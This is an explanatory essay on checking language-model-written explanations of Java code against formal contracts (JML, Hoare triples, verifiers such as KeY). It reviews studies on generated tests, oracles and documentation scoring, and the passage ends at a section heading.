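# Checking AI-written explanations of software against formal contracts, and why the method falters for learned systems

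## Contracts, verifiers and learned policies: the background

In software engineering, a contract is a machine-checkable statement of what a piece of code requires of the code that calls it and what it guarantees in return. Programmers mostly use contracts to find bugs. More recently, researchers have tried using them to check explanations of programs written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These explanations are fluent but sometimes false, and tying them to contracts gives a tool something definite to check against the code. The approach suits ordinary programs, which have a text to check. It falters for neural networks that have learned to make decisions, because they lack much of what it relies on.

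### Design by contract

The method and its name come from Bertrand Meyer, who built contracts into the programming language Eiffel. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each party's duty is usually a benefit for the other. For example, the courier can ignore packages that are too heavy or unpaid for. Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a client who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the delivery, and the courier cannot add conditions afterwards.

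In software, the client is the code that makes a call, and the supplier is the routine it calls (in Java, a method). The caller must ensure the precondition, which has to hold before the call, and the method must ensure the postcondition, which has to hold after it. A failed precondition therefore means a bug in the caller, and a failed postcondition means a bug in the method. Meyer adds the class invariant, a condition on every object of a class. It must hold once the object exists and after each call from outside, though it may fail temporarily while a method is running.

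Meyer argued against defensive programming, the textbook advice that every routine should check everything, even what its caller has already checked. Redundant checks make software more complex, and Meyer considered complexity the worst obstacle to reliability. His rule was therefore strict, requiring that a condition appear either in the precondition or in an "if" inside the body, but never in both. As a result, anyone who tries to explain the code from the body alone, and finds no test there, cannot tell whether the programmer forgot the test or left it to the caller.

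*Design by Contract with JML* (Leavens and Cheon, 2006) gives a related example of a square-root method that computes roots to seven decimal places when its contract requires only four. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether the other three places were intended or are an accident that the next release may remove.

### One class and its contract

The Java Modeling Language, or JML, is a notation for writing contracts in Java source files; *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes it as the standard one for Java. The contracts sit in comments that begin with an at-sign, so the Java compiler ignores them and JML tools read them. Here is a small bank account with its contract:

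```java
public class Account {
  private /*@ spec_public @*/ int balance;

  //@ public invariant balance >= 0;

  /*@ requires 0 < amount && amount <= balance;
    @ assignable balance;
    @ ensures balance == \old(balance) - amount;
    @*/
  public void withdraw(int amount) {
    balance = balance - amount;
  }
}
```

The `invariant` line specifies that the balance is never negative between calls. The `requires` line gives the precondition, that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance. The `ensures` line gives the postcondition, in which `\old(balance)` is the balance at the moment of the call. (The `spec_public` annotation only lets a public contract mention a private field.) JML also has `\result` for the value that a method returns, so a method `getBalance()` could have the postcondition `\result == balance`. The method `withdraw` returns nothing, and the *Java Modeling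 Language (JML) Reference Manual* (Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich, 2026) classes the use of `\result` in such a method as a type error.

The `assignable` clause lists the memory locations that the method may change, here only the balance. Without it, a version of `withdraw` that subtracted the right amount but also erased the owner's address would still meet its postcondition. Burdy, Cheon and colleagues (2004) note in *An overview of JML tools and applications* that such "frame conditions" were not part of traditional design by contract, but that some verification tools require them.

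Their own example is a `Purse` class whose `debit` method is close to `withdraw`, except that `debit` may throw an exception, in which case the contract requires the balance to stay as it was. If someone calls `withdraw` with 150 when the balance is 100, the contract guarantees nothing, and the body will produce a balance of −50.

### From a method to a formula

The logic underneath is older than Eiffel. In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that joins a precondition P, a program Q and a result R. It means that if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. People now usually write it {P} Q {R} and call it a Hoare triple. It has no force if Q never finishes, but `withdraw` contains no loop and no further calls, so the question does not arise. With b₀ as a name for the starting balance, the triple for `withdraw` is:

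{ 0 < amount ≤ balance ∧ balance ≥ 0 ∧ balance = b₀ }
balance := balance − amount
{ balance = b₀ − amount ∧ balance ≥ 0 }

A verifier is a tool that tries to prove such a triple for all permitted inputs. The usual procedure goes like this.

1. The verifier gathers what it may assume at the start. That is the precondition, plus the invariant, plus the equation that fixes b₀.
2. It gathers what must hold at the end, which is the postcondition and the invariant again.
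3. It gets rid of the program. Hoare's axiom of assignment does this by substitution: whatever is to be true of a variable after an assignment must be true, beforehand, of the expression on the right-hand side. So the verifier replaces `balance` by `balance − amount` throughout the goal and obtains balance − amount = b₀ − amount ∧ balance − amount ≥ 0.
4. It joins the two halves into one formula, called a verification condition, and sends it to a solver:

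(0 < amount ≤ balance ∧ balance ≥ 0 ∧ balance = b₀) → (balance − amount = b₀ − amount ∧ balance − amount ≥ 0)

The solver is typically an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula about data such as numbers and arrays. It receives the negation of the condition and looks for a balance and an amount that make the assumptions true and the goal false. No such values exist here, because the first half of the goal follows from balance = b₀ and the second from amount ≤ balance, so the method meets its contract. If the programmer had left out "amount ≤ balance", the solver could have returned a balance of 5 and an amount of 8, which would leave a balance of −3 and break the invariant.

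The proof doesn't use the condition that the amount is positive, because in ordinary arithmetic a withdrawal of −10 is a deposit of 10 and the proof still holds. But Java's `int` type has a largest value, and a number that passes it wraps round to a negative one. If an account held that maximum, withdrawing −1 would leave it enormously overdrawn. Requiring a positive amount prevents this and also records that a withdrawal is not a deposit.

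How a tool treats integers therefore affects what its proofs guarantee. *The Java Verification Tool KeY* (Beckert, Bubel and colleagues, 2025) describes three settings in KeY, an academic verifier for Java. The default treats `int` values as unbounded mathematical integers, which keeps proofs simple but is unsound. For example, a `deposit` method that added any positive amount would pass verification but could still break the invariant in a running program. The second setting requires the user to prove that no overflow occurs. The third models Java's arithmetic accurately but makes proofs harder.

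Unlike the procedure above, KeY also works forwards. It runs the method on symbols instead of numbers, records each assignment as a pending substitution, and applies the substitutions to the postcondition at the end. For `withdraw`, this produces the same formula. KeY has its own prover for such formulas and can also call SMT solvers. OpenJML, the other main verifier for JML, relies on SMT solvers. Loops take more work in either case because they need a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. In KeY, the user has to supply the invariant.

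Contracts also let a verifier check a program one method at a time. Suppose a method `payRent()` calls `withdraw(500)`. The verifier proves that the balance is at least 500 before the call, then assumes only the postcondition of `withdraw`, without analyzing its code again. Beckert and colleagues give this as the reason verification can handle large programs. It should also help with explaining them, since a true statement about `payRent()` can rely on the contract of `withdraw` without anyone rereading its code.

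### Proof and runtime checking

Checking the same contract while the program runs takes less work. A tool can compile the clauses into the program as tests, run the program, and report any clause that is false. In *How the Design of JML Accommodates Both Runtime Assertion Checking and Formal Verification*, Leavens, Cheon and colleagues (2003) present JML as a common notation for both uses, so that a programmer need not write everything twice.

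OpenJML's *JML Tutorial* explains that a successful proof covers every legal input, while a runtime check covers only the test cases somebody ran. If `withdraw` took an extra unit as a fee whenever the amount exceeded 10,000, a test suite with withdrawals of 20, 50 and 900 would report no violation. A verifier would fail to prove the postcondition, and the solver could return 10,001 as a counterexample.

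But a failed proof is harder to interpret than a failed test. When a runtime check reports a violation, some clause of the contract was false on that run. When a verifier fails to find a proof, the code may be wrong, the contract may be wrong, or both may be fine and the proof too hard for the tool. Burdy and colleagues point out that whether a program meets its specification is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so each tool trades automation against the range of properties and code it can handle. For someone checking an explanation, "not proved" is a weaker verdict than "false", and it would be a mistake to report an unproved claim as false.

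### Using contracts to keep prose true

JML lets a programmer write an English phrase between the marks `(*` and `*)` anywhere that a condition may stand. Cok and colleagues give such a phrase the fixed value "true", so the clause `ensures (* overdrafts are impossible *)` passes whatever the code does, and only a human reader can judge it. Likewise, only a human reader can judge a language model's explanation, which is longer and usually reads well.

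The proposal is to change that by anchoring, which means tying a sentence of an explanation to a formal statement that a tool can check against the system being explained. For example, the sentence "`withdraw` lowers the balance by exactly the amount requested" corresponds to the `ensures` clause above, which the verifier proves. Most people would believe the sentence "if the request exceeds the balance, `withdraw` rejects it and leaves the account unchanged," because most bank software behaves that way. As a contract, it becomes the precondition `amount > balance` with the postcondition `balance == \old(balance)`, and a balance of 5 with an amount of 8 refutes it.

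One version of the proposal gives the model a contract before it writes the documentation. *Formal Methods Meets Readability* (2025) observes that models often struggle to infer a program's implicit invariants from its code, and hypothesizes that JML annotations will help a model write documentation closer to what the program does. It tests this by comparing documentation of the same classes with and without annotations. The annotations may well improve the documentation, but they do not check it, because a model can still misreport a correct contract. The other version turns the sentences of an existing explanation into contracts and runs a verifier on them. This checks the explanation, provided that each contract means what its sentence means. Some sentences, such as one explaining why the bank wanted the method, have no matching contract, and a contract can pass the verifier while ruling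 out almost nothing.

It also matters who writes the contract. *Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification* (2025), which connects a language model to KeY, warns that when the model supplies even the top-level contract, a proof guarantees only that code and contract are consistent with each other. This is a serious defect for verification but less serious for explanation, where agreement with the code is part of the goal. If a bug made `withdraw` subtract the amount twice, a model could write the postcondition `balance == \old(balance) - 2 * amount`, the verifier could prove it, and the matching sentence would accurately describe a faulty method. The proof could not support any sentence about what the method is supposed to do, which would require a contract from someone who knows the intended behavior.

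### Learned policies

A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. Suppose the bank replaces its rules with a network that receives the balance, the amount and some facts about the customer, then approves the withdrawal, refuses it or asks for identification. Nobody wrote the rule it follows. A training procedure adjusted the network's weights, a large set of numbers, until its choices scored well. The program that runs the network consists of generic instructions to multiply, add and pass results on, which would be the same for a network that approved everything. Hoare's 1969 paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. This remains true of a network if the weights count as part of the text, and a tool can sometimes prove things about it. But no line in that text corresponds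 to "balance = balance − amount", no method boundaries divide the work into separate tasks, and usually nobody has written down what the network should do in every state. An explainer can still say "it refuses withdrawals that would overdraw the account", and this will sound just as convincing as the sentence about `withdraw` did.

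## Sorting an explanation into claims a contract can and cannot check

Suppose a language model reads the `withdraw` method and explains it like this:

> `withdraw` subtracts the amount from the balance. It changes nothing else. It refuses withdrawals larger than the balance. It runs in constant time. The programmer wrote it this way to avoid overdraft fees.

A verifier can check only some of these five sentences, though all of them read equally well. Some are behavioral claims, about the inputs, outputs and changes a caller could observe. Others are mechanistic claims, about how the code produces that behavior. The last is a purpose claim, about why somebody wanted the code or wanted it written that way.

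| Sentence | Kind of claim | Matching formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| It subtracts the amount | behavioral | `ensures balance == \old(balance) - amount` |
| It changes nothing else | behavioral | `assignable balance` |
| It refuses withdrawals larger than the balance | behavioral | a separate case for `amount > balance` |
| It runs in constant time | mechanistic | a `duration` clause with a fixed number |
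| The programmer wrote it this way to avoid overdraft fees | purpose | none |

The `assignable` clause is slightly stricter than the sentence it checks. It covers every assignment made during the run, so a version that overwrote the owner's address and then restored it would break the clause, even though the caller would see no change.

"Refuses" could mean that the method quietly leaves the account alone, or that it throws an exception. A Java programmer would probably expect the exception, which looks like this in JML:

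```java
/*@ requires amount > balance;
  @ assignable \nothing;
  @ ensures false;
  @ signals_only IllegalArgumentException;
  @*/
```

No normal return can satisfy `ensures false`, and JML by default also forbids a method to run forever, so the method must end by throwing the listed exception. A `signals` clause, the more obvious choice, would be too weak on its own because, as Cok and colleagues explain, it gives a condition that must hold if the method throws an exception but doesn't require the method to throw one. The sentence is false of `withdraw` on either reading, but a contract can still check it.

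JML does have a clause for running time, `duration`, which sets a worst-case limit measured in units of the Java virtual machine's fastest instruction, excluding garbage collection. Cok and colleagues list it among the advanced clauses, which tools may support less well. The explanation's claim of "constant time" is also uninformative, because Java's `int` has a largest value. Even a version of `withdraw` that subtracted one unit at a time would finish within a fixed limit, after about two billion passes. Whoever writes the clause has to choose a number, which the explanation doesn't give.

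No contract clause matches the sentence about overdraft fees. The invariant `balance >= 0` is related to it, but the proof of that invariant would be the same whether or not the programmer had overdraft fees in mind. Evidence for the sentence would have to come from a design document, a commit message or the programmer.

People who study code comments use similar categories. *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023) uses "what", "why", "how-to-use", "how-it-is-done", "property" and "others", where "property" includes preconditions and postconditions. Its example of a "why" comment is "Get a copy of the map (for diagnostics)". A contract could cover the copying but not the purpose in brackets, so a single sentence sometimes has to be split between the two kinds of claim.

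In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model label the comments that 13 language models wrote in their own solutions to programming puzzles. Comments that explained a choice made up 3.5% to 40.7% of the comment lines, depending on which model wrote them. These figures are only a rough guide to how much of a typical explanation is about reasons, because the label also covers remarks such as "use a hash map to save time", which someone could partly check, and because puzzle solutions aren't written for a bank or its customers. But the claims a contract cannot check may be the ones readers need most. *What do class comments tell us?* (2020) notes that questions about rationale and intent are among those developers find hardest to answer.

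### Two sorting methods with one contract

A contract on inputs and outputs cannot reach the mechanism at all. Take a program that always finishes and always gives the same result from the same starting state, and write f(s) for its result from state s. The program meets its contract if, for every s,

Pre(s) → Post(s, f(s)).

The program's text does not appear in this condition, so if two programs compute the same f, either both meet the contract or neither does.

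Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, give a good example. They specify sorting with two postconditions: the new array is a permutation of the old one, and its elements are in increasing order. Selection sort finds the smallest element, swaps it into first place, and repeats this on the rest. Insertion sort takes the next element and inserts it where it belongs among those already in order. On the array [2, 3, 1] they proceed as follows:

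| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [2, 3, 1] | [2, 3, 1] |
| After one pass | [1, 3, 2] | [2, 3, 1] |
| After two passes | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |

The claim "It repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number" is true of selection sort and false of insertion sort. Both algorithms meet the contract, and for plain numbers no stronger postcondition could distinguish them.

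When records have equal keys, selection sort and insertion sort compute different functions. If records a and b both have the key 2, selection sort turns [2a, 2b, 1] into [1, 2b, 2a], while insertion sort gives [1, 2a, 2b]. The contract accepts both results only because it puts no condition on ties. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that a test that expects one particular order of equal keys can impose a requirement nobody stated. Because the outputs differ, "It keeps equal items in their original order" is a behavioral claim, and a stronger postcondition could check it.

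### Statements inside the code

To check a mechanistic claim, somebody has to put formal statements inside the program. In both sorts the main loop keeps a counter i, and before each pass the first i elements are in order. For selection sort, Furia and colleagues add a further loop invariant:

for every k from i to n, a[1..i−1] ≤ a[k].

In words, the invariant is that nothing in the finished part is larger than anything still to come. After one pass i is 2, so the finished part is just the first element. The invariant holds for selection sort, whose first element is 1, followed by 3 and 2, but fails for insertion sort, whose first element is 2 with a 1 still to come. The invariant therefore formalizes the sentence "the finished part always holds the smallest numbers" in a way that distinguishes the two programs.

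This works because `i` is a named variable and the head of the loop is a fixed point in the program for evaluating the condition. In JML, programmers can also put an `assert` at other points in a method. Just before selection sort makes its swap, an assertion could require the chosen element to be no larger than any other remaining one, which is very close to the English sentence. Furia and colleagues describe a loop invariant as showing what the loop is meant to achieve and how, which is roughly what a reader wants from a mechanistic explanation. A trained network has no ready-made names and places like these, so mechanistic claims about networks need other methods.

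Still, an invariant narrows down the mechanism without always identifying it. A bubble sort that moved the smallest remaining number to the front by swapping neighbors would satisfy the same condition at the head of its main loop. It's not clear that any set of conditions could capture "this is selection sort" exactly. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no precise equivalence relation sorts programs into algorithms, partly because people can reasonably disagree about particular cases. An explainer would do better to state the specific facts that make the name appropriate. Those facts go out of date sooner than a contract does. A programmer who replaces one sort with the other can keep the contract but must remove the inner assertions.

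### Matching the code and matching the intent

Someone who asks whether an explanation is right may want to know whether it matches the code, or whether the code does what people wanted. The philosophical essay *Computational Intention* distinguishes whether a specification and a program agree from which one governs the other. The verifier does the same calculation whichever one governs, but a disagreement means that the other is wrong. The code governs when a reader checks an explanation, so a sentence that disagrees with the code is wrong, whereas the contract governs when a bank verifies its software, so the code is at fault.

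A contract that a model infers from the code can only check whether the prose matches the code, as with the version of `withdraw` that subtracted the amount twice. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, make a similar distinction for oracles, which supply the expected answers in tests. Their running example is a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the programmer forgot that most century years are not leap years, so the function returns "true" for 1900. An implementation-derived oracle takes its answer from the code and gives "true". A specification-derived oracle takes its answer from a description of what the function should do and gives "false". The resulting assertions have the same form, so nobody could tell from the syntax which one to trust.

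Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models. The main authority was a specification in 35 studies, the code or its existing tests in 17, and the model's existing knowledge in another 17. They advise asking what one would cite to defend a verdict.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often generated tests record bugs as intended behavior. They took 145 code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three open-source Python projects, and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Between 8.4% and 16.9% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. In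 one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, and the generated test passed only if the code raised the resulting error.

The setup partly explains this result, because the model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given. But anyone producing a contract to match existing code would work the same way. These were tests and the faults were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to contracts, though the mechanism should. Charoosaei and colleagues also found that 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the project history they followed.

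Models can make the same substitution when asked to judge. In an example from *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model rejected an assertion, saying the method "is expected to return -2", an expectation it had taken from the code.

One precaution is to withhold the code from the model. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) gives the model only a function's signature and documentation, and asks it for a contract. This found a function whose code and documentation disagreed. A contract inferred from the code could not have revealed that disagreement. The disagreement doesn't show which of the two was wrong, and documentation can be out of date.

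### Who can say that a contract is right

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research thinks this regress stops only at a person. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) starts with a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number. Another wants [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that was repeated. Either reading can become an exact postcondition, and a verifier can prove a program correct against either. The verifier has no access to the original request, so its proof doesn't show whether the postcondition matches what the user meant. Tests can check code, but there is no independent standard for checking a new specification, because the intent is in the user's head. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

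Taken literally, this claim is too strong. The calendar's rules determine whether 1900 was a leap year, whatever the user thinks. Lahiri's own article describes 3DGen, a system that starts from the public documents defining network protocols and has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. But somebody still has to judge whether the formal version matches the document's meaning. The argument still holds if "the user" includes whoever has authority over what the program is for. For `withdraw`, that is the bank, not necessarily the programmer.

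*AfterVibe* (2026) offers a more convenient criterion, that a specification is correct if it can regenerate functionally equivalent code. This is a sensible test of whether a specification captures what a program does, but not of whether it captures what the program was meant to do, because a specification that reproduced a bug would pass.

Lahiri's practical answer is to ask the user small questions. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and shows the user a concrete case. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder can rule out every candidate that keeps duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The effect is large, but the study was small and used benchmark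 problems. The method also leaves most of a contract unconfirmed when the user has approved only a few examples.

### What a partial contract is good for

Even if nobody can certify a complete contract, Lahiri recommends writing lightweight, partial specifications where a request is likely to be ambiguous enough that different models would answer it with code that behaves differently. In earlier work that Lahiri co-wrote, postconditions generated by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large Java collection, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers invariants from program runs.

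*SpecProbe* (2025) gives an example of a contract that is useful despite containing very little. The documentation of a Java text-parsing method says that it will "consume a quoted string", which implies that the reading position must move forward. The faulty version returned the right text but, in one branch, did not move the position. A postcondition requiring only that the position advance exposes the bug, though it does not check whether the returned text is correct.

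The case for partial contracts is even stronger for explanations, since most sentences in an explanation describe only part of what the code does. Checking "The balance never goes negative" requires only the invariant. Checking "It subtracts the amount" requires one `ensures` clause, even if nobody has specified what happens to the transaction log. Sentences with "only", "always" or "nothing else" require more of the contract. "It changes nothing else" can be checked only if the `assignable` clause accounts for everything the method might modify, so a postcondition about the owner's address alone is not enough.

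A partial contract can also provide indirect evidence about a purpose claim. If the bank's code let balances go negative, a reader would have some reason to doubt that the programmer wrote it to avoid overdraft fees. The negative balances wouldn't refute the claim, because programmers often fail to achieve what they intended.

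## Giving contracts to the model that writes the explanation

The simplest way to use a contract is to put it in the model's prompt. Juan Carlos Recio Abad, Rubén Saborido and Francisco Chicano of the University of Málaga tried this in *Formal Methods Meets Readability*. They had a model document each of seven medium-complexity Java classes twice, once with a JML contract and once without. The classes came from open-source projects such as Google's Guava library. A chain of three tools generated the contracts, which limits what the experiment can show.

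### From tests to a contract

Recio, Saborido and Chicano give more detail on the early steps in a short companion paper, *Automatic Documentation of Java Code with Formal Specifications using Artificial Intelligence* (2025). EvoSuite first uses evolutionary search to write unit tests that exercise as much of the code as possible. Daikon then runs the tests and looks for patterns in the values. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) explain in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* that Daikon fills in a fixed library of templates with the program's variables and discards any candidate that a run contradicts. Its results can therefore only be as good as the tests, which is why EvoSuite runs first. *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM Generated Counterexamples* (2026) calls this dependence on the tests a fundamental weakness of the approach.

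The surviving candidates are still guesses. Arvan and colleagues asked reviewers to examine 50 Daikon invariants from real projects without telling them which tool had proposed each one. The reviewers judged that 38 held on the test runs but not in general. To filter out such invariants, the Málaga team passed its own to KeY and deleted any that KeY could not prove.

Even with this filter, the contracts can be incomplete or misleading. Suppose the tools processed `withdraw`, which does not check for overdrafts. EvoSuite has no information that callers should not overdraw. If one of its tests withdraws 150 from a balance of 100, Daikon records a balance of −50 and drops "the balance is never negative", which is the invariant the bank cares about most. If every test happens to withdraw less than the full balance, Daikon could instead report the precondition `amount < balance` and the postcondition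 `balance > 0`. KeY would then prove the postcondition, because a verifier assumes the precondition without checking whether it is too narrow. The contract would be true of the code, but a model given it might write that customers cannot empty their accounts.

### The scores

For each class, the team removed all existing comments and made one version with the surviving JML and one without. xAI's Grok-3 model used the same prompt template to write Javadoc, Java's standard documentation comments, for both versions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 model then scored the results several times, and the team averaged the scores.

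"Contract accuracy" measured the share of JML clauses that the documentation reflected correctly. "Completeness" measured how much of the method's behavior, parameter constraints and return value the documentation covered. With JML, completeness rose from 85% to 92% for class-level documentation and from 87% to 92% for methods.

A third score, for similarity, averaged about 85% in both conditions, and the team concludes that JML adds coverage without much changing the core description. But the method section defines this score as the similarity between the documentation and what the code does, while the results table defines it as the similarity between the two Javadocs. If the table is right, the two texts resembled each other but could have shared the same mistakes.

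The paper gives detailed figures for three methods, all from one Guava class:

| Method | JML clauses | Contract accuracy, without → with JML | Completeness, without → with JML | Similarity of the two Javadocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `isInetAddress` | 9 | 54% → 82% | 62% → 94% | 39% |
| `textToNumericFormatV4` | 15 | 81% → 84% | 79% → 90% | 85% |
| `textToNumericFormatV6` | 32 | 82% → 87% | 85% → 92% | 87% |

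The contract accuracy of `isInetAddress` with JML is 94% in the text but 82% in the table. The table has 94% as the completeness score, so someone probably copied the wrong column. If so, the gain in contract accuracy is 28 points rather than 40.

The team also reports a threshold effect, in which JML helps more when a class has a richer set of invariants. Among these three methods, however, the one with the fewest clauses gained the most. This doesn't refute the claim, because the claim is about classes and the team picked two of the methods for having the lowest and highest scores, but the paper offers little other evidence for it. The paper also doesn't report how many times Claude scored each text, how much the scores varied, or any test of statistical significance. With seven classes, a gap of five or seven points could easily be partly noise.

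### A contract that `return true` would satisfy

The method `isInetAddress` takes a string and returns true if the string is a valid internet address. The team presents it as a case where the documentation benefited greatly from JML. The paper prints eight clauses for the method, though the table counts nine. One is a precondition that the string is not null. The other seven are postconditions, none of which refers to the return value (`\result`). Six require certain values to stay unchanged, and one requires the objects for recognizing dots and colons to belong to the same Java class.

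In the Guava source code, the four constants in these clauses are `private static final`, so Java itself prevents any method from reassigning them. The remaining value is the input string, and Java strings cannot change. The seven postconditions would therefore hold whatever the method did, and this version would meet the printed contract:

```java
/*@ requires ipString != null;
  @ ensures ANY4 == \old(ANY4);
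  @ ensures LOOPBACK4 == \old(LOOPBACK4);
  @ // and five more postconditions
  @*/
public static boolean isInetAddress(String ipString) {
  return true;
}
```

The precondition is useful because the real method crashes on a null string. But most readers would want something closer to Guava's *Class InetAddresses*, the library's documentation page. It explains what true and false mean, and notes that the method accepts digits from other scripts. It also warns that a related method, `forString`, can still fail on an address that `isInetAddress` has accepted. None of this is in the printed clauses, so the rise in completeness from 62% to 94% probably didn't come from information about the result.

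The problem is mainly with Daikon, whose templates cannot express "is a valid internet address". Arvan and colleagues found a similar limitation with a type-conversion method in Spring, a widely used Java framework. Daikon reported only that the method left one field unchanged. Their own tool, Oca, gets candidate invariants from a language model and then tests them as Daikon does. It reported that the method returns the input unchanged when the input already has a suitable type. In the blinded review, 9 of 50 Oca invariants were false in general, compared with 38 for Daikon. KeY would have removed many of Daikon's false invariants, but it could not have added the interesting ones that Daikon never proposed. Repeating the Málaga experiment with contracts like Oca's would test the idea much better.

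### Marking against the prompt

Even with better contracts, the scoring would favor the JML condition, because Claude compared the documentation with the specifications that KeY had verified, and Grok-3 received those specifications only in that condition. The higher score suggests that the model passes on much of the information it is given, but it doesn't show that the documentation is better.

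Guava's own description of `isInetAddress` covers none of the eight printed clauses, so a literal count would give it zero for contract accuracy. Yet the documentation that Grok-3 wrote without JML scored 54%. Grok-3 was unlikely to cover half the clauses without seeing them, so the scorer was probably giving a general impression rather than counting.

The abstract mentions "expert analysis", but the paper describes no human raters, and it's not obvious how far to trust a model in their place. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. Nine people rated 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, three for each summary. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, reached an agreement of 0.58 with the human ratings of how well the Java summaries covered the content, while the people reached 0.81 among themselves (1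 is perfect agreement). GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, and *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, lists several studies in which models and people agreed strongly. I expect current models to do better, but even a perfect judge would not help if it had to use the same marking scheme.

The experiment also lacks a condition that adds some other kind of information. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that adding the surrounding class or module, with its existing documentation, brings model-written summaries closer to the developers' own. Both Málaga conditions included the whole class, but without its comments. Perhaps restoring the comments would have helped as much as adding JML, with less effort. More clauses aren't always better. In *SemLoc* (2026), which uses invariants to locate bugs, Daikon produced 78 invariants per program, and adding them to a model's own 3.4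 lowered accuracy for both models tested.

### Tests the writer has not seen, and human readers

A fairer measure would use an answer key that appears in neither prompt. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026) propose such a measure in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*. They remove a Python function's body, ask a model to rebuild it from the documentation and the rest of the file, and run the project's tests on the rebuilt code. With documentation from a single prompt, the rebuilt code passed for 81 of 238 functions (34.0%). Their tool, Documentary, compares the rebuilt code with the original and revises the documentation where they differ, which raised the figure to 53.4%.

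By this measure, a Javadoc would score no higher for listing the unchanged constants of `isInetAddress`. The measure can also miss errors, since the tests may not detect a difference and the rebuilding model may write correct code despite a false sentence in the explanation.

Eghbali and colleagues also gave 11 people small editing tasks. On a five-point scale, the participants rated Documentary's text at 3.76 for helping them understand the code, and the projects' original documentation at 2.58. But they took an average of 6.48 minutes per task with either.

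No one appears to have repeated the Málaga comparison with human readers. In the closest study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their co-authors (2026) showed 86 Python programmers a function and a postcondition, usually with a comment describing the postcondition, and asked whether the postcondition was correct. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and the comments did not help overall.

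Participants were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones, and more confident than with no comment at all (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). One incomplete comment, for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements shared by two lists, omitted "unique". These results are some reason to value a method that reduces omissions. But exact comments were not significantly better than none, so complete documentation may help readers less than its completeness score suggests. These participants could see the code and the postcondition, though, and someone who reads only the Javadoc might gain more.

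### No check on the sentences

Including a contract in the prompt may help a model leave less out of its explanation. The body of `withdraw` doesn't show that the caller must prevent overdrafts, but the precondition `requires amount <= balance` does, so a model given the contract can mention it. The Málaga scores are consistent with this, but they don't measure how much readers benefit.

A model can still get the explanation wrong when it is given the contract. For example, given `requires ipString != null`, it could write that `isInetAddress` returns false for a null string, when the method actually crashes. The mistake is plausible because many methods do return false for null. KeY would not catch the error, because it runs before the model writes the explanation.

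Stronger proofs would not change this. In their companion paper, Recio and colleagues describe a stricter pipeline that translates the JML into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, and has language models write the proofs. In preliminary trials, fine-tuned models succeeded 29% of the time, and models that looked up relevant material succeeded 19%. Another model then writes documentation from the proven theorem and the annotated code. Recio and colleagues call this "mathematically-verified documentation", but the proof covers only the theorem. They think people will probably have to evaluate the text.

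*Next Steps in LLM-Supported Java Verification* describes a setup that includes the missing check, but for JML rather than prose. The model writes the JML, and KeY tries to verify it. If the proof fails, the model receives information about the failure and has to correct its work. KeY cannot verify a Javadoc sentence until someone has translated it into JML.

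## Translating an explanation into contracts and checking the translation

Before a verifier can check the sentence "the balance always stays positive", somebody has to turn it into a formula. The literal translation is `balance > 0`, which is false of the `Account` class because a customer can withdraw everything and leave a balance of 0. But people often use "positive" to include zero, and a translator who knew the code might write `balance >= 0`. That is the class's own invariant, so the verifier proves it. A checking tool would then mark the sentence as verified, and a reader who took it literally would believe something false.

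The possible difference in meaning between a sentence and the contract written for it is the translation gap. The proof in this example is correct, but it is a proof about the formula. Whether it tells us anything about the sentence depends on how the two are related. If s is what the sentence means and φ is the contract, then:

- a proof that the code meets φ shows that the sentence is true only if φ implies s;
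- a counterexample to φ shows that the sentence is false only if s implies φ.

A contract that is too weak can hide an error, and one that is too strong can make a true sentence look false. Lahiri uses "intent gap" for the distance between what people informally want and what a program does. Checking an explanation is a narrower problem because the sentence already exists, but it can still be ambiguous.

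### A correct proof of a faulty argument

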